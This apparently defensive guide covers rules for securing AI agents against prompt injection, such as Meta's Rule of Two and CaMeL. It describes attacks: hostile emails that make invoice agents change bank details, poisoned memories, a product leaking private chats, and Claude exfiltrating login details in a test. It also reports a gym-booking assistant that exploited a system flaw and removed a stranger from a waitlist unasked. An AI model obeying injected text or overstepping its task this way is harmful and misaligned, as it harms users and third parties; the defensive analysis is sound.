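| No | Yes | No | Answering questions about a team's own accounts | Allowed | A wrong answer |
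| No | No | Yes | Running code in an empty test environment | Allowed | Wasted computing time |
| Yes | Yes | No | Comparing an outsider's draft with client files | Allowed | A hidden instruction distorts the comparison |
| Yes | No | Yes | Filling in forms on public websites | Allowed | Spam, or damage to other people's sites |
| No | Yes | Yes | Sending a regulator a report from a team's own accounts | Allowed | The agent sends the wrong figures |
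| Yes | Yes | Yes | Answering customers' emails from company records | Only with supervision | Theft or damage, if the supervision fails |

One tool can supply two properties, which makes it easy to miscount. Opening a live web page adds A, and it also adds C because the site's operator sees the request. An assistant that can open any web page and read one confidential file therefore has all three properties, even without access to email.

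### Meta's examples

Meta starts with Email-Bot, an imaginary agent that summarises a user's new emails and replies to them. It has all three properties, so a spam email could get it to forward private emails from the inbox to an attacker. Meta describes three ways to prevent this.

Email-Bot could avoid untrusted input by reading only messages from trusted senders, such as close friends. The user would then have to handle mail from everyone else, which is probably most of the mail they wanted help with. Email-Bot could instead avoid access to sensitive data by working in a test environment without the real inbox. This protects the inbox but is of little use to anyone except Email-Bot's developers.

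In the most practical version, Email-Bot reads everything but can write only to trusted recipients, or to others once a person has checked the draft. It can no longer reply to strangers automatically. Email-Bot still sends email, but Meta counts property C as removed because a control limits where the email can go. Whether an agent counts as having a property can therefore depend on how well a control works.

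Meta's travel assistant searches the web and holds the user's personal details so that it can make bookings. Meta restricts its ability to change things or communicate externally (C) by requiring the user to confirm every reservation or payment and by stopping the assistant from opening web addresses it has written itself. Because of the confirmation requirement, the assistant can't buy a cheap ticket that appears while the user is asleep.

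A web research assistant has to fill in forms and send many requests to unfamiliar sites, so Meta restricts its access to private data (B). The assistant's browser runs in an isolated environment without the user's logged-in accounts, which rules out subscription databases and company files. Meta makes an exception for whatever the user types in the original request. If a laboratory describes its unpublished idea there, the assistant has private data from the start. Meta addresses this only by telling users how their data might be shared.

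The last example is an internal coding agent that changes a company's live systems with few human checks. Meta filters every source by author to keep out untrusted input, and employees can review files that the filter blocks by mistake. Engineers lose easy access to public documentation and to outsiders' bug reports and code, which make up much of what programmers read.

### Three ways to change the contract review

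The contract review breaks the rule, because the assistant has all three properties.

If the firm removes untrusted input, the assistant can compare the client's own earlier drafts and email the result to the deal team. But it can't read the new draft, which is the document the lawyer needs help with.

If the firm removes sensitive access, the assistant can explain the new draft's clauses and look up any regulations they cite, but it can't identify how the draft differs from what the client wanted. Leaving out only the price memo would not satisfy the rule, because the earlier drafts are also confidential and the lawyer's mailbox is a sensitive system.

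If the firm removes the assistant's ability to change or send things, the assistant can still write the full comparison in the chat. This option limits the assistant the least by far, and it is close to what ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode provides.

The rule is stricter than the test for an outbound channel in that it would stop the assistant from saving the comparison in the deal team's folder. Saving a file changes state even when no outsider can see the file.

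### Why the rule covers changes as well as leaks

The third condition of Willison's lethal trifecta is the "ability to externally communicate" in a way that could steal data. Meta's condition C covers that and also any change an agent can make, whether or not an outsider sees it. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed the addition because the trifecta covers only data theft, and prompt injection can cause worse harm.

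Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, tested an attack on a team of AI agents that processes a company's invoices. A malicious email tells the agents to change a supplier's bank account in the company's records. If they obey, the next payment to that supplier goes to the wrong account. Closing every channel that could leak data would not prevent this, because no confidential data leaves the company. An attacker could also use an agent to delete records or weaken a security setting.

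An organisation that worries only about confidentiality may therefore find C too strict, and could reasonably let the lawyer's assistant save to the deal team's folder. An organisation whose agents handle money or run live systems needs the wider condition.

### Damage without private data

Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison objected that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm even without access to private data. An exception for that pair would fix the problem, but he thought it would make the rule less simple.

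Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system as well as private data. An agent without B, such as one working in an isolated environment, can write and communicate freely, "but not with any systems that matter" for its user's security. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk" and called the rule a minimum bar for preventing the worst outcomes.

This answers most of the objection but makes B harder to judge. An administrator can look up whether an agent has permission to open the client's folder, but to decide whether a system "matters", the administrator must work out what an attacker could do with it.

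Ayzenberg's reply also concerns only harm to the agent's own user. An agent with no sensitive access could still post false reviews or send junk messages to thousands of strangers. Meta lists spam among the threats the rule does not address.

### Assistants that need all three

Many people want an assistant that reads their messages, knows their affairs and acts for them. Meta conceded in 2025 that some popular uses would not fit the rule well, such as background work where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective.

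In September 2026 Meta (2026) launched Muse, a personal agent of this kind. Muse can read a user's email, remember their preferences, fill in forms and buy things. It keeps working after the user closes the app, but asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase. A separate agent called Sentinel has to approve everything Muse sends to the internet. Sheasha (2026) explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Meta designed the system assuming that Muse may be under attack.

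The rule allows Muse to have all three properties because Sentinel and the user supervise it, so Muse's safety depends on how well they supervise it. People are often poor supervisors. Anthropic, for example, found that its users approved about 93% of permission requests.

Sentinel has also failed. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*, reports that in November researchers found a chain of flaws that could let one malicious web page expose users' private chats. Sentinel did not intervene as the conversations went out, according to Antipov (2026) in *ИИ больше нельзя верить* ("AI can no longer be trusted").

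The Rule of Two requires a "reliable" check but sets no standard for reliability. A firm that connects an agent like Muse to client files has to set that standard itself.

### Hostile text that outlasts a session

The rule applies to one session at a time and treats a new session as a clean start. But many assistants keep memories and files between sessions. Suppose a lawyer's AI assistant, with no access to private data, reads a hostile web page on Monday and saves a false "preference" from it. On Tuesday the lawyer gives the assistant access to the client's files and email, but no outside documents. Each session appears to follow the rule, but Tuesday's session loads the attacker's text, so it has all three properties.

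Antipov reports that a single web page made Muse, a real product, rewrite its own memories. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* calls a poisoned memory "a backdoor that loads every session" and advises organisations to log each new memory as a security event. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a poisoned memory's influence can spread to other users as well as later tasks.

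The rule's wording doesn't settle whether saving a memory counts as changing state. If it does, the lawyer's assistant still has all three properties when memory is on, even with email and browsing off. Turning memory off for sensitive work is safer. An organisation should also treat anything an assistant saves after reading untrusted content as untrusted until someone has checked it.

*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) points out that in a long session, a later task can read whatever an earlier one left in the conversation, including passwords. Starting a new session for each task prevents this.

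### Several agents that each follow the rule

Hostile text can also move between agents. In Alhindi's invoice team, one agent reads suppliers' emails and can do nothing else. The other four can see private records and change things, but none of them reads email. Each agent therefore follows the rule. But the agents pass text to one another, so a note in an email can reach the coordinator, which can change suppliers' bank details.

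Alhindi extends the rule to a whole team of agents by tracing which agents untrusted text can reach and which ones private data can reach. The team breaks the rule if any agent that both can reach can also change state or send something out. All four of the agents that never read email fail this test.

Alhindi then sent the team the malicious email in 40 separate runs. The note reached the coordinator in 23 of them, and in 7 the coordinator changed the supplier's account. The attacker received no money, because the agents had approved each invoice with the old account details before the change.

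Replacing the email agent with an ordinary program solved the problem. The program copies only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier from each email, and no part of the note reached any agent in another 40 runs.

The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small, old model. Current models would probably follow the note less often, but the text could still take the same route. The ordinary program works well when a task needs only a few fixed fields, but the contract review needs the other side's exact wording.

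### Yes-or-no answers to questions of degree

The rule ignores degrees of trust and sensitivity. An email from a supplier of ten years is usually safer than one from a stranger, although Alhindi's malicious email came from the supplier's usual address, as if someone had taken over the mailbox. A home address and a price memo are both private data, but one is worth far more to a thief than the other.

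This can produce odd results. An assistant that reads restaurant reviews, knows the user's address and orders a $15 lunch has all three properties, so it needs supervision. Meta's coding agent has only two, so it can change a company's live systems with almost no supervision.

The rule also doesn't define how far a control must narrow a property before the property counts as removed. Alhindi ran another test on simulated banking and office-chat tasks, in which the operating system let each agent use only the functions its task needed. Successful attacks fell from 48% to 7%. About half of the remaining attacks used the agent's permission to send money to pay the attacker, which is still possible when a task requires the agent to make payments.

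OpenAI recommends a graded measure called the "blast radius", which is the harm an agent could still do with all its controls working. This would distinguish an agent ordering lunch from one working on live systems. It also takes more judgement, because two administrators would probably agree on whether an agent reads outside email but might disagree widely about how much harm it could do.

### Mistakes without an attacker

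Meta says the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes. This matters most for agents that can access sensitive systems or data and take actions but read only trusted text, because the rule lets them run unsupervised.

OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The company may permit both the supplier and the amount, but nobody has authorised the agent to enter into a contract. No hostile text is involved, so keeping out untrusted input would not help. The company needs a separate limit on what the agent can commit it to.

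### When to use the rule

The Rule of Two works best as a quick check before anyone connects a new tool. An administrator who knows what an assistant can read, open and change can apply it in a few minutes, without estimating how often attacks occur or how well the model resists them.

Software can also apply the rule. Meta suggests that tools declare which properties they add, so that a platform can allow a call, refuse it or ask for approval. Once a session has read a stranger's email and opened a client's file, for example, the platform could block every tool that sends or changes anything. The labels have to be accurate, though. If someone labels web search only as a source of untrusted input, the platform will leave it on, and search queries can reveal confidential details.

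When an assistant has all three properties, the rule requires the organisation to remove one or add supervision, but doesn't specify which. The task often determines the choice, as in the contract review. If the work needs all three, as answering customers' emails does, the organisation has to decide whether supervision is good enough, which depends on how much harm a leak or a wrong action could do.

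## Rules based on data sensitivity and possible harm

Many organisations already classify their data by how much harm its disclosure would do, for example as public, internal or sensitive. Hospitals, universities and government departments now use such classes to decide which AI products, and sometimes which features, staff may use. The Rule of Two treats an office seating plan and a price memo alike if both are private, whereas a rule based on classes can set loose limits for the seating plan and strict ones for the memo.

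Other rules are based on what the assistant does rather than what it reads. An administrator grades each action by who could see its effects or whether anyone could undo them.

### Tables that match tools to data classes

The simplest tables rate each product as a whole. *Using AI Tools with University Data*, from Southern Methodist University in Texas, allows ChatGPT with private data but not restricted data, and Claude only with public data. The university adds that approving a platform does not approve all its connectors, plugins and agents, which may send data to other services. Staff therefore can't tell from the table whether they may connect ChatGPT to a mailbox.

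Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *AI and Generative Technology Use at CUIMC* rates editions and modes of the same product separately. Its sensitive class includes patient records and other data that identifies people. These are some of the entries:

| Tool | Sensitive data | Confidential or internal data | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal chatbot accounts | No | No | Yes |
| Columbia ChatGPT Education | Yes | Yes | Yes |
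| ChatGPT desktop, Chat | No | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT desktop, Codex | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT desktop, Work | No | No | Yes |
| Claude desktop, Chat | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude desktop, Code | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude desktop, CoWork | No | No | Yes |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Yes | Yes | Yes |

ChatGPT Work and CoWork, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, get the same rating as a personal account. This makes sense for ChatGPT Work because it can operate a browser and use connected apps, which give it many ways to send data out.

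The rating for Codex is more surprising, since Codex is also an agent. OpenAI's January list, *ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT Regulated Workspace Features* (2026), lets healthcare customers turn on Codex and Agent Mode only for work that involves no patient data. OpenAI warns that Codex can work on the open internet, where it is exposed to prompt injection and data theft. OpenAI may have cleared Codex for patient data since then, but a hospital that wants to copy Columbia's table should check first.

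OpenAI's list covers individual features. With patient data, ChatGPT may search the web and run Deep Research only offline. Lockdown Mode is stricter about Deep Research and turns it off. Washington University in St. Louis also runs ChatGPT in a workspace meant for health data, but leaves out Canvas, which OpenAI's list includes. Two hospitals that say they have "approved ChatGPT for patient data" may therefore have approved different features.

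### Keeping sensitive data out of web searches

Separate rules for web search vary between organisations. Northeast Ohio Medical University (NEOMED) turned off web search in Copilot for everyone, so that staff and students could use Copilot with the university's most sensitive data. NEOMED's *Microsoft Copilot*, published in May 2026, says the university did this because search queries go to Bing, which has different terms from Copilot. The university expects Copilot to give poor answers about current grant deadlines, last month's dementia research or today's weather, but good ones when asked to summarise an attached document or explain the difference between two privacy laws.

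The Australian Department of Finance lets staff use web search for ordinary work. IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* describes how the department divides Microsoft 365 Copilot into two modes. Staff may not use "web mode" with personal, sensitive or classified information. They may use "work mode", which runs inside the department's own network, with sensitive and protected information if they have registered the use. Digital Watch's *Australian Finance Department releases internal AI guidance* adds that staff who want to use personal information must also complete a privacy assessment and consult the privacy team.

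Software can also apply such rules to each prompt. In March, Microsoft (2026) announced a check that stops Copilot from using a prompt for an outside web search if the prompt contains certain types of sensitive information. Copilot can still answer from internal sources. The University of Kentucky's *Understanding How Microsoft 365 Copilot Uses Your Data* describes a similar check, which tells users to change a prompt that contains protected data.

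NEOMED's approach is the most reliable because nobody has to judge whether a question is sensitive, but people lose live search even for harmless questions, such as checking the weather. The Finance rule is less restrictive, but it fails when someone in a hurry uses the wrong mode. Checking each prompt is the least disruptive, but it only stops what the software recognises, such as an identity number with a predictable format. It may miss a sentence about the lowest price a client would accept, which has no such format. Copilot can also take search terms from a document the user has open, so checking the prompt may not be enough.

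Rules that depend on data classification fail when files are mislabelled. Queensland Government's *Controlling the exposure of data with M365 copilot and Microsoft copilot* (2024), which the state repealed in February 2026, warned that Copilot might build a web query from misclassified sensitive files, and that users cannot predict what such a query will contain. It advised agencies that could not accept this risk to consider turning web search off. This is a good reason for the law firm to turn web search off for the whole deal team instead of asking each lawyer to label every file correctly.

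### Connectors and the data they can reach

A connector is harder to rate than a file because it gives the assistant access to more than the user asked about. A doctor may want only the time of a meeting, but the assistant searches a mailbox that also contains patients' test results. It is therefore safest to rate a connector by the most sensitive data it can reach.

Stanford's rules for its medical school are consistent with this. Its *Available Connectors for AI Services* allows Claude with some high-risk data, but not with patient data. For medical school users, Stanford also disables Claude's connectors for Zoom, Microsoft 365 and Google's file services "regardless of data classification", with no exceptions. Stanford approves ChatGPT for patient data and disables only its Zoom connector for these users. Stanford doesn't explain the difference, but a likely reason is that it can't be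 sure a doctor's mailbox contains no patient data.

Stanford also warns researchers not to put unpublished data into queries to outside research services, because the vendor may log the queries. The same caution applies to ordinary web search, which Stanford offers in all three of its main assistants.

Other universities also approve connectors one at a time. Under the University of Georgia's *Integration Request Guidelines for AI Tools*, a request to connect an assistant to the university's Microsoft or Google accounts must pass tests by its red team (security staff who try to break into systems). For a scheduling service with no sensitive data, the system's owner can decide. The University of Missouri's *ChatGPT Security Standard* bars health staff from using any connector without documented approval, and from putting any health information into ChatGPT, even with names removed.

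### What approval for a data class leaves out

Approval of an AI tool for a data class often depends more on the provider than on the risk of attack. Columbia attributes the different ratings of two Google Gemini editions to HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and Georgia asks whether a contract guarantees the protections the data needs. These checks are sensible because the provider receives the data even if nobody attacks. But a good contract with OpenAI or Microsoft does not stop a hidden instruction from making the AI send a patient's record to someone else.

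A doctor at Columbia might use an approved assistant to summarise a referral letter from an unfamiliar clinic alongside the patient's history. The table permits this because the tool is approved for patient data. It doesn't cover whether an outsider wrote the letter or whether the session has an open outbound channel, so the hospital has to check both separately.

Products also change faster than the tables are updated. Columbia warns that new features may appear before its IT staff have reviewed them, and Missouri tells health staff not to use a new feature until they confirm that someone has approved it. If the product allows it, an administrator should keep new features off until they have been reviewed, because few users will check a table each time a new feature appears.

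### The six agencies' advice on agents

The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published joint guidance on AI agents on 1 May 2026. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

The agencies recommend an allowlist of tools and the specific versions staff have checked. The version matters because a supplier can change what a tool does after the organisation has approved it. Somebody also has to keep the list current, since an outdated list can leave an agent with access it should no longer have.

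The agencies advise widening access in stages. An agent might start in an isolated test environment or with a few functions, and gain more access and independence as tests go well. If it fails, the organisation should remove some of that access. In one of their scenarios, a company instead gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once. An attacker later takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alarm.

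The agencies also want agents to fail safe by stopping and handing the matter to a person when uncertain. If the lawyer's assistant cannot tell whether a recipient belongs to the deal team, it should not send the email. This helps with uncertain cases, but a model that has accepted a hidden instruction may not detect any uncertainty and may carry on. Ordinary software should therefore fail safe too, for example by blocking all email when it cannot load the list of approved recipients.

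Some actions need a person's approval no matter how confident the agent appears. The agencies say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which ones. Their examples include deleting critical records and sending data out of the network.

### Whether the limit to low-risk work can hold

The agencies say in their own introduction that agents increasingly operate in defence and critical infrastructure. Much of their advice would also be unnecessary if organisations restricted agents to low-risk work. For example, they call for a person to approve "high stakes actions", which an agent restricted in this way should never attempt.

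Other official advice is less strict. The summary by CISA (2026), the US agency that co-wrote the guidance, mentions only the warning against broad access, not the limit. *What is MCP?*, the law firm Reed Smith's summary of guidance from another co-author, the US National Security Agency, recommends separating tools that handle public information from tools that handle sensitive data, which assumes some tools will handle sensitive data. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency expects government to move from experiments with agents to active use, and asks for controls proportionate to that use.

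The limit also combines data sensitivity and possible harm, but a task can involve one without the other. The Australian Department of Finance says it has limited its use of AI to low-risk cases, yet it lets staff use Copilot with protected information. Summarising a protected document for someone who is already allowed to read it involves sensitive data, but the summary stays inside the department and a person can check it. Changing the settings of a public website can be risky even though it involves no secrets.

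An absolute ban on sensitive work is therefore unlikely to last, and some of the agencies' own governments already allow some. It is still a good starting point. An organisation can begin with low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and require a specific justification and named controls before giving an agent access to anything more sensitive. The agencies say their caution is necessary until security practices and standards mature, which suggests they expect the limit to loosen.

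Organisations can also do some sensitive work without using an agent. The guidance distinguishes agents, which plan and act without needing a person at each step, from generative AI, which produces text or images for people to use. When the lawyer's assistant has browsing, email and connectors turned off, it just reads the files the lawyer uploads and writes a comparison. That makes it much closer to generative AI, so the lawyer can arguably review the contract without breaking the agencies' limit.

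### OpenAI's ranking of app actions

OpenAI ranks the actions of connected apps for administrators who put staff in Lockdown Mode. The last column gives illustrative examples that do not come from OpenAI.

| Action | OpenAI's rating | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reading from or writing to an untrusted app | High risk | Looking up a company through an unknown vendor's server |
| Writing to a trusted app when outsiders might see the result | High risk | Commenting on a draft shared with the other side |
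| Searching an index of company files that administrators manage | Medium risk | Finding an earlier contract |
| Reading from a trusted app | Medium risk | Opening a file in the firm's own storage |
| Writing to a trusted app when only trusted people can see the result | Medium risk, but higher than reading | Saving a comparison in the deal team's folder |

OpenAI recommends against using the high-risk actions in Lockdown Mode and advises caution with the others. No action in the ranking counts as low risk, because even a safe read can bring secret data into a session that has another way to send it out.

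Whether an action can leak data depends on whether an attacker could see its effect. A thief gains nothing from making an assistant write down a client's price unless the thief can read what it wrote. Dividing actions into reads and writes would not show which effects an attacker could see, and the same is true of outbound channels generally.

Visibility is hard to judge because it depends on settings outside the assistant. For example, the firm might let ChatGPT post in a chat channel that only the deal team can read. If someone later invites an outside consultant to the channel, the same permission becomes high risk, even though nobody has changed anything in ChatGPT.

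A firm with a duty of confidentiality should consider all unauthorised readers, not only attackers, because showing the price memo to an employee who isn't cleared for the deal may also break that duty.

### Actions that nobody can undo

OpenAI designed its ranking to prevent data theft, so it helps little with other kinds of harm. For example, deleting the only signed copy of a contract is medium risk in the ranking if the firm trusts the app, because only the firm can see the effect. The six agencies advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

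An incident in Australia shows why the last of these matters. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that a man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. The assistant found a flaw in the booking system and reserved classes months beyond the normal limit. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it found that the system let one customer cancel another's place and removed a stranger from the list. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that he asked the assistant to put the person back, and it replied that it couldn't.

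The user had not approved the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described the incident on 11 August as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves a goal through a shortcut that conflicts with the user's intent. Nobody had attacked the assistant or hidden instructions in anything it read.

The agency responded by repeating that individuals should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. But most people would consider booking a gym class low-risk and non-sensitive, since the request involved no secrets and the worst outcome anyone would have expected was a missed class. The harm came from one action the assistant took while carrying out the request, so grading the task by risk and sensitivity would not have prevented it.

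The agency also recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, especially those that involve outside services or other people, and this advice fits the case better. An approval step before any cancellation would have given the user a chance to see whose place the assistant was about to cancel.

An allowlist is safer than a list of forbidden irreversible actions, which might have missed this one because nobody would think to forbid something the booking system should never have allowed. If ordinary software had limited the assistant to booking a class for its user and cancelling that user's own bookings, the software would have refused the request to remove a stranger. A rule that permitted "access to the gym's booking system" would not have blocked it.

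Visibility and reversibility are separate questions, as these examples show:

| | Someone can undo it | Nobody can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Only trusted people can see it | Saving a comparison in the deal team's folder | Deleting the only signed copy of a contract |
| Outsiders can see it | Reserving a hotel room with free cancellation | Emailing the price memo to the other side |

Deleting a message doesn't make an outsider forget the secret they read in it. Every disclosure of sensitive data therefore belongs in the bottom right-hand cell, so leaks justify stricter limits than most other mistakes of the same size.

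Whether someone can undo a change also depends on time. If an agent replaces a supplier's bank details, an accountant can restore the old ones in a minute, but must do so before the next payment goes out to prevent it from going to the wrong account. An organisation should count an action as reversible only if somebody would notice the mistake in time and be able to correct it. The gym's staff could presumably have restored the stranger's place by hand, but the assistant and its user could not.

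Some universities already grade agents by what they do. Harvard's *AI Features* limits agents to data at Level 3 or below on the university's own scale. It also tells staff not to let an agent send messages, change records, submit forms or deploy code without careful human review. The University of St. Thomas' *University Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tiers* sorts tools by how independently they work. Tools that carry out workflows need human approval and may take only limited actions on their own. Tools that coordinate work across several university systems also need senior management review.

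### Where these rules disagree with the Rule of Two

The gym assistant shows how the Rule of Two can be too lenient. If its user trusts the gym's booking system, the assistant reads no untrusted content. It has only two of the rule's properties, access to his account and the ability to change bookings, so the rule lets it work unsupervised. A rule based on reversibility would require approval before the assistant removed anyone from a waiting list.

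The Rule of Two can also be too strict. Suppose an assistant reads an employee's email and adds any events it finds to a calendar that only the employee can see. It reads messages from strangers, has access to a private inbox and changes a record, so it has all three properties and the rule requires supervision. A rule based on possible harm could let it run unsupervised if software limits it to adding entries to that calendar. The worst a hostile email could then do is insert a false appointment, which the employee can delete.

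That second judgement depends on facts an administrator could easily get wrong, such as whether the assistant can also invite guests or whether the employee has shared the calendar with a client. The Rule of Two would require supervision either way, so nobody would have to check. Grading by harm can avoid needless approvals, but counting capabilities is safer unless the administrator knows exactly what an assistant can do and who can see the result.

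## What to do when sensitive work needs a blocked tool

Closing the outbound channels works for the contract review until the lawyer needs outside information. Suppose the new draft cites a regulation that may have changed last month, and the client wants to know what liability caps are usual in its industry. The lawyer could turn browsing back on, but the session already contains the other side's draft and the price memo.

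To get the answer with less exposure, the lawyer can split the work between two sessions, or use one session and change what it can access partway through. The firm can also use software that tracks where each piece of data came from, or have a person approve each risky action.

### Splitting the work between two sessions

The lawyer can research the public web in one session and do the confidential work in another:

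1. Start a new chat with web search on and connectors and memory off. Upload nothing.
2. Ask about the regulation and the usual caps in general terms, without naming the client, the other side or the deal.
3. Open the sources the assistant cites and check that they support its answer.
4. Write a short note with the current rule, the figures and where they came from.
5. Start a second chat with the outbound tools off. Upload the draft, the client's files and the note, and ask for the comparison.

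A hostile web page can influence the first session, but that session contains no secrets to steal. The other side's draft can influence the second session, but the assistant cannot send anything out from it. Each session therefore satisfies the Rule of Two.

The method can fail if the lawyer's question reveals too much. Asking what cap is usual when a mid-sized Danish pump maker sells its repair business could identify the deal to a search provider, even though the lawyer uploaded no files. This is most likely when the closed session raises a follow-up question. The lawyer should write that question personally and not paste in a query written by the assistant in the closed session. That assistant has read the price memo and possibly a hidden instruction, so its query might contain the price.

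The note can also cause trouble, because the model treats text that the lawyer pastes into a chat as the user's own words and gives it more authority than a web page. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into running a prompt. The prompt read like routine instructions, but one step sent stored login details to an outside address. Claude carried out the theft in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on what Claude could reach would have prevented the theft.

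The lawyer's closed session has such a limit, so a bad note could distort the comparison but not cause the price to leak. The lawyer is also less likely to bring in a hidden instruction by writing a few facts in their own words than by copying a page.

A company can automate the split by having one agent read the web and report to another. Anthropic warns that the second agent may trust the report too much because it came from the first agent rather than from an unfamiliar website.

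Splitting the work takes a few minutes and needs no new software. It suits tasks with a handful of outside questions, but an analyst whose every search depends on the previous confidential finding would have to copy notes constantly.

### Switching access partway through a session

A short note is not enough if the assistant needs 40 pages of official guidance. The assistant could instead read the guidance online and keep it in the same session, as long as it loses its connection before it sees the client's files. Meta describes this one-way switch in its article on the Rule of Two:

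1. The session starts with web access and no private data.
2. The assistant does its research.
3. Software turns off every tool that can communicate with the outside.
4. Only then does the software let the assistant read internal files.
5. The outbound tools stay off until the session ends.

The order matters because whatever the assistant reads stays in the session. If it browses first, a hostile page might contain an instruction to send out any prices the assistant finds later. That instruction is still there when the assistant opens the price memo, but by then it has no connection through which to send the prices.

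If the assistant reads the memo before it opens the hostile page, the price is already in the session and the assistant can send it out at once. Even without an attacker, it might put a detail from the memo into a search query by mistake. Turning off ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode halfway through a confidential chat creates the same risks, because it loosens access after confidential material is already in the session.

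Ordinary software has to operate the switch, because a hidden instruction could cause the model to delay it. The software also has to stop anything the assistant started earlier, such as a program that could still have a network connection when the client's files arrive. Meta doesn't explain how to build this, so a firm would need a product that supports the switch or a developer who can add it.

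The switch protects the client's price about as well as two sessions do, but it protects the comparison less because all the web text stays in the session, including any instruction to misreport a clause. With two sessions, a lawyer who writes a note by hand leaves out most of that text.

### Tracking where each piece of data came from

Both of those methods close the whole session once it contains a secret. Software can be more selective if it labels each piece of data and checks the labels before every tool call. The assistant could then email the comparison to a colleague on the deal but not to the other side.

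Willison proposed a forerunner in 2023 that uses two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. Its answers go into named containers, which the privileged model can pass along without reading their contents.

Researchers later found a flaw in this design, which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. A hidden instruction in the notes can't change the plan, but it can make the quarantined model return an attacker's address instead of Bob's.

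Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich addressed this in 2025 with a system called CaMeL:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before anyone opens the notes.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program step by step. It calls the quarantined model when it needs something from the notes, such as the address.
3. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything derived from that value gets the same tags.
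4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a written policy to the tags. If an address came from an untrusted document and isn't already on a trusted list, the interpreter can refuse to send the email or ask the user.

In the contract review, the comparison would carry a tag that lets only the deal team read it. The interpreter would block any attempt to send it to anyone else, even if the model followed the hidden instruction. The assistant could still look up a regulation that the lawyer had named in the request. If the name came from the confidential draft, the search query would carry the same tag, and the interpreter would block the search or prompt the user for approval.

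CaMeL can't guarantee a correct comparison, because the quarantined model still reads the hostile draft. Someone also has to write and update the policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says that asking ordinary users to think about such policies makes him "deeply nervous".

Microsoft's system, FIDES, uses similar labels but chooses each step after seeing the result of the previous one. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how FIDES hides untrusted text from the main model and can have a quarantined model answer a question about that text with only "yes" or "no". For example, the quarantined model could answer whether an email asks for a meeting, and the one-word answer would leave an attacker almost no room for an instruction.

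The labels can prevent accidents as well as attacks. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer his emails. Priya has sent him unpublished sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has written to ask about them. Only people who could read both emails may read a reply that draws on both:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco is not in the result, so the software won't send him the reply automatically. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, it would.

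### How much work the labelled agents completed

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a standard set of 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. They combined the tasks with 36 attack goals, such as sending the attacker money. An ordinary agent running on GPT-4o carried out 152 attacks. FIDES carried out 21 when it hid untrusted text without enforcing a policy, and none with policy checks on.

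The checks also stopped a lot of legitimate work. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Simulated account | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four accounts, the unprotected agent completed 84% of the tasks and FIDES 50%. Some of this loss was intentional, because many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which a policy against prompt injection has to block. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o mishandled the hidden values. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model that is also old by now, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

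AgentDojo may still make such systems look more useful than they are. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL stops nearly every attack on AgentDojo and still completes many of the tasks, but that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan. The paper introduces 60 harder tasks that all require this. These tasks also include helpful instructions from outsiders, such as a shop's checkout page that tells the customer to log in first. CaMeL completed far fewer of these tasks because it depends on a plan it makes before reading anything.

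This matters little for the contract review, where the lawyer can list the steps in advance, but a great deal for an assistant that handles a complaints inbox, because each email may call for something different. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) quotes researchers who openly accept this trade-off. Their designs "explicitly prevent" agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

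### What researchers improved in 2026

Cautious tracking tends to spread labels too widely. If an answer draws on one of ten documents, the software may give it the labels of all ten, which can eventually stop the agent from sending anything. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs affected a result and drops the labels from the rest. In tests, it removed more unnecessary labels than any of the seven methods it was compared with, and it kept the important ones in almost all the attacks. But the estimates can be wrong, so this approach gives up some of the certainty that makes labels attractive.

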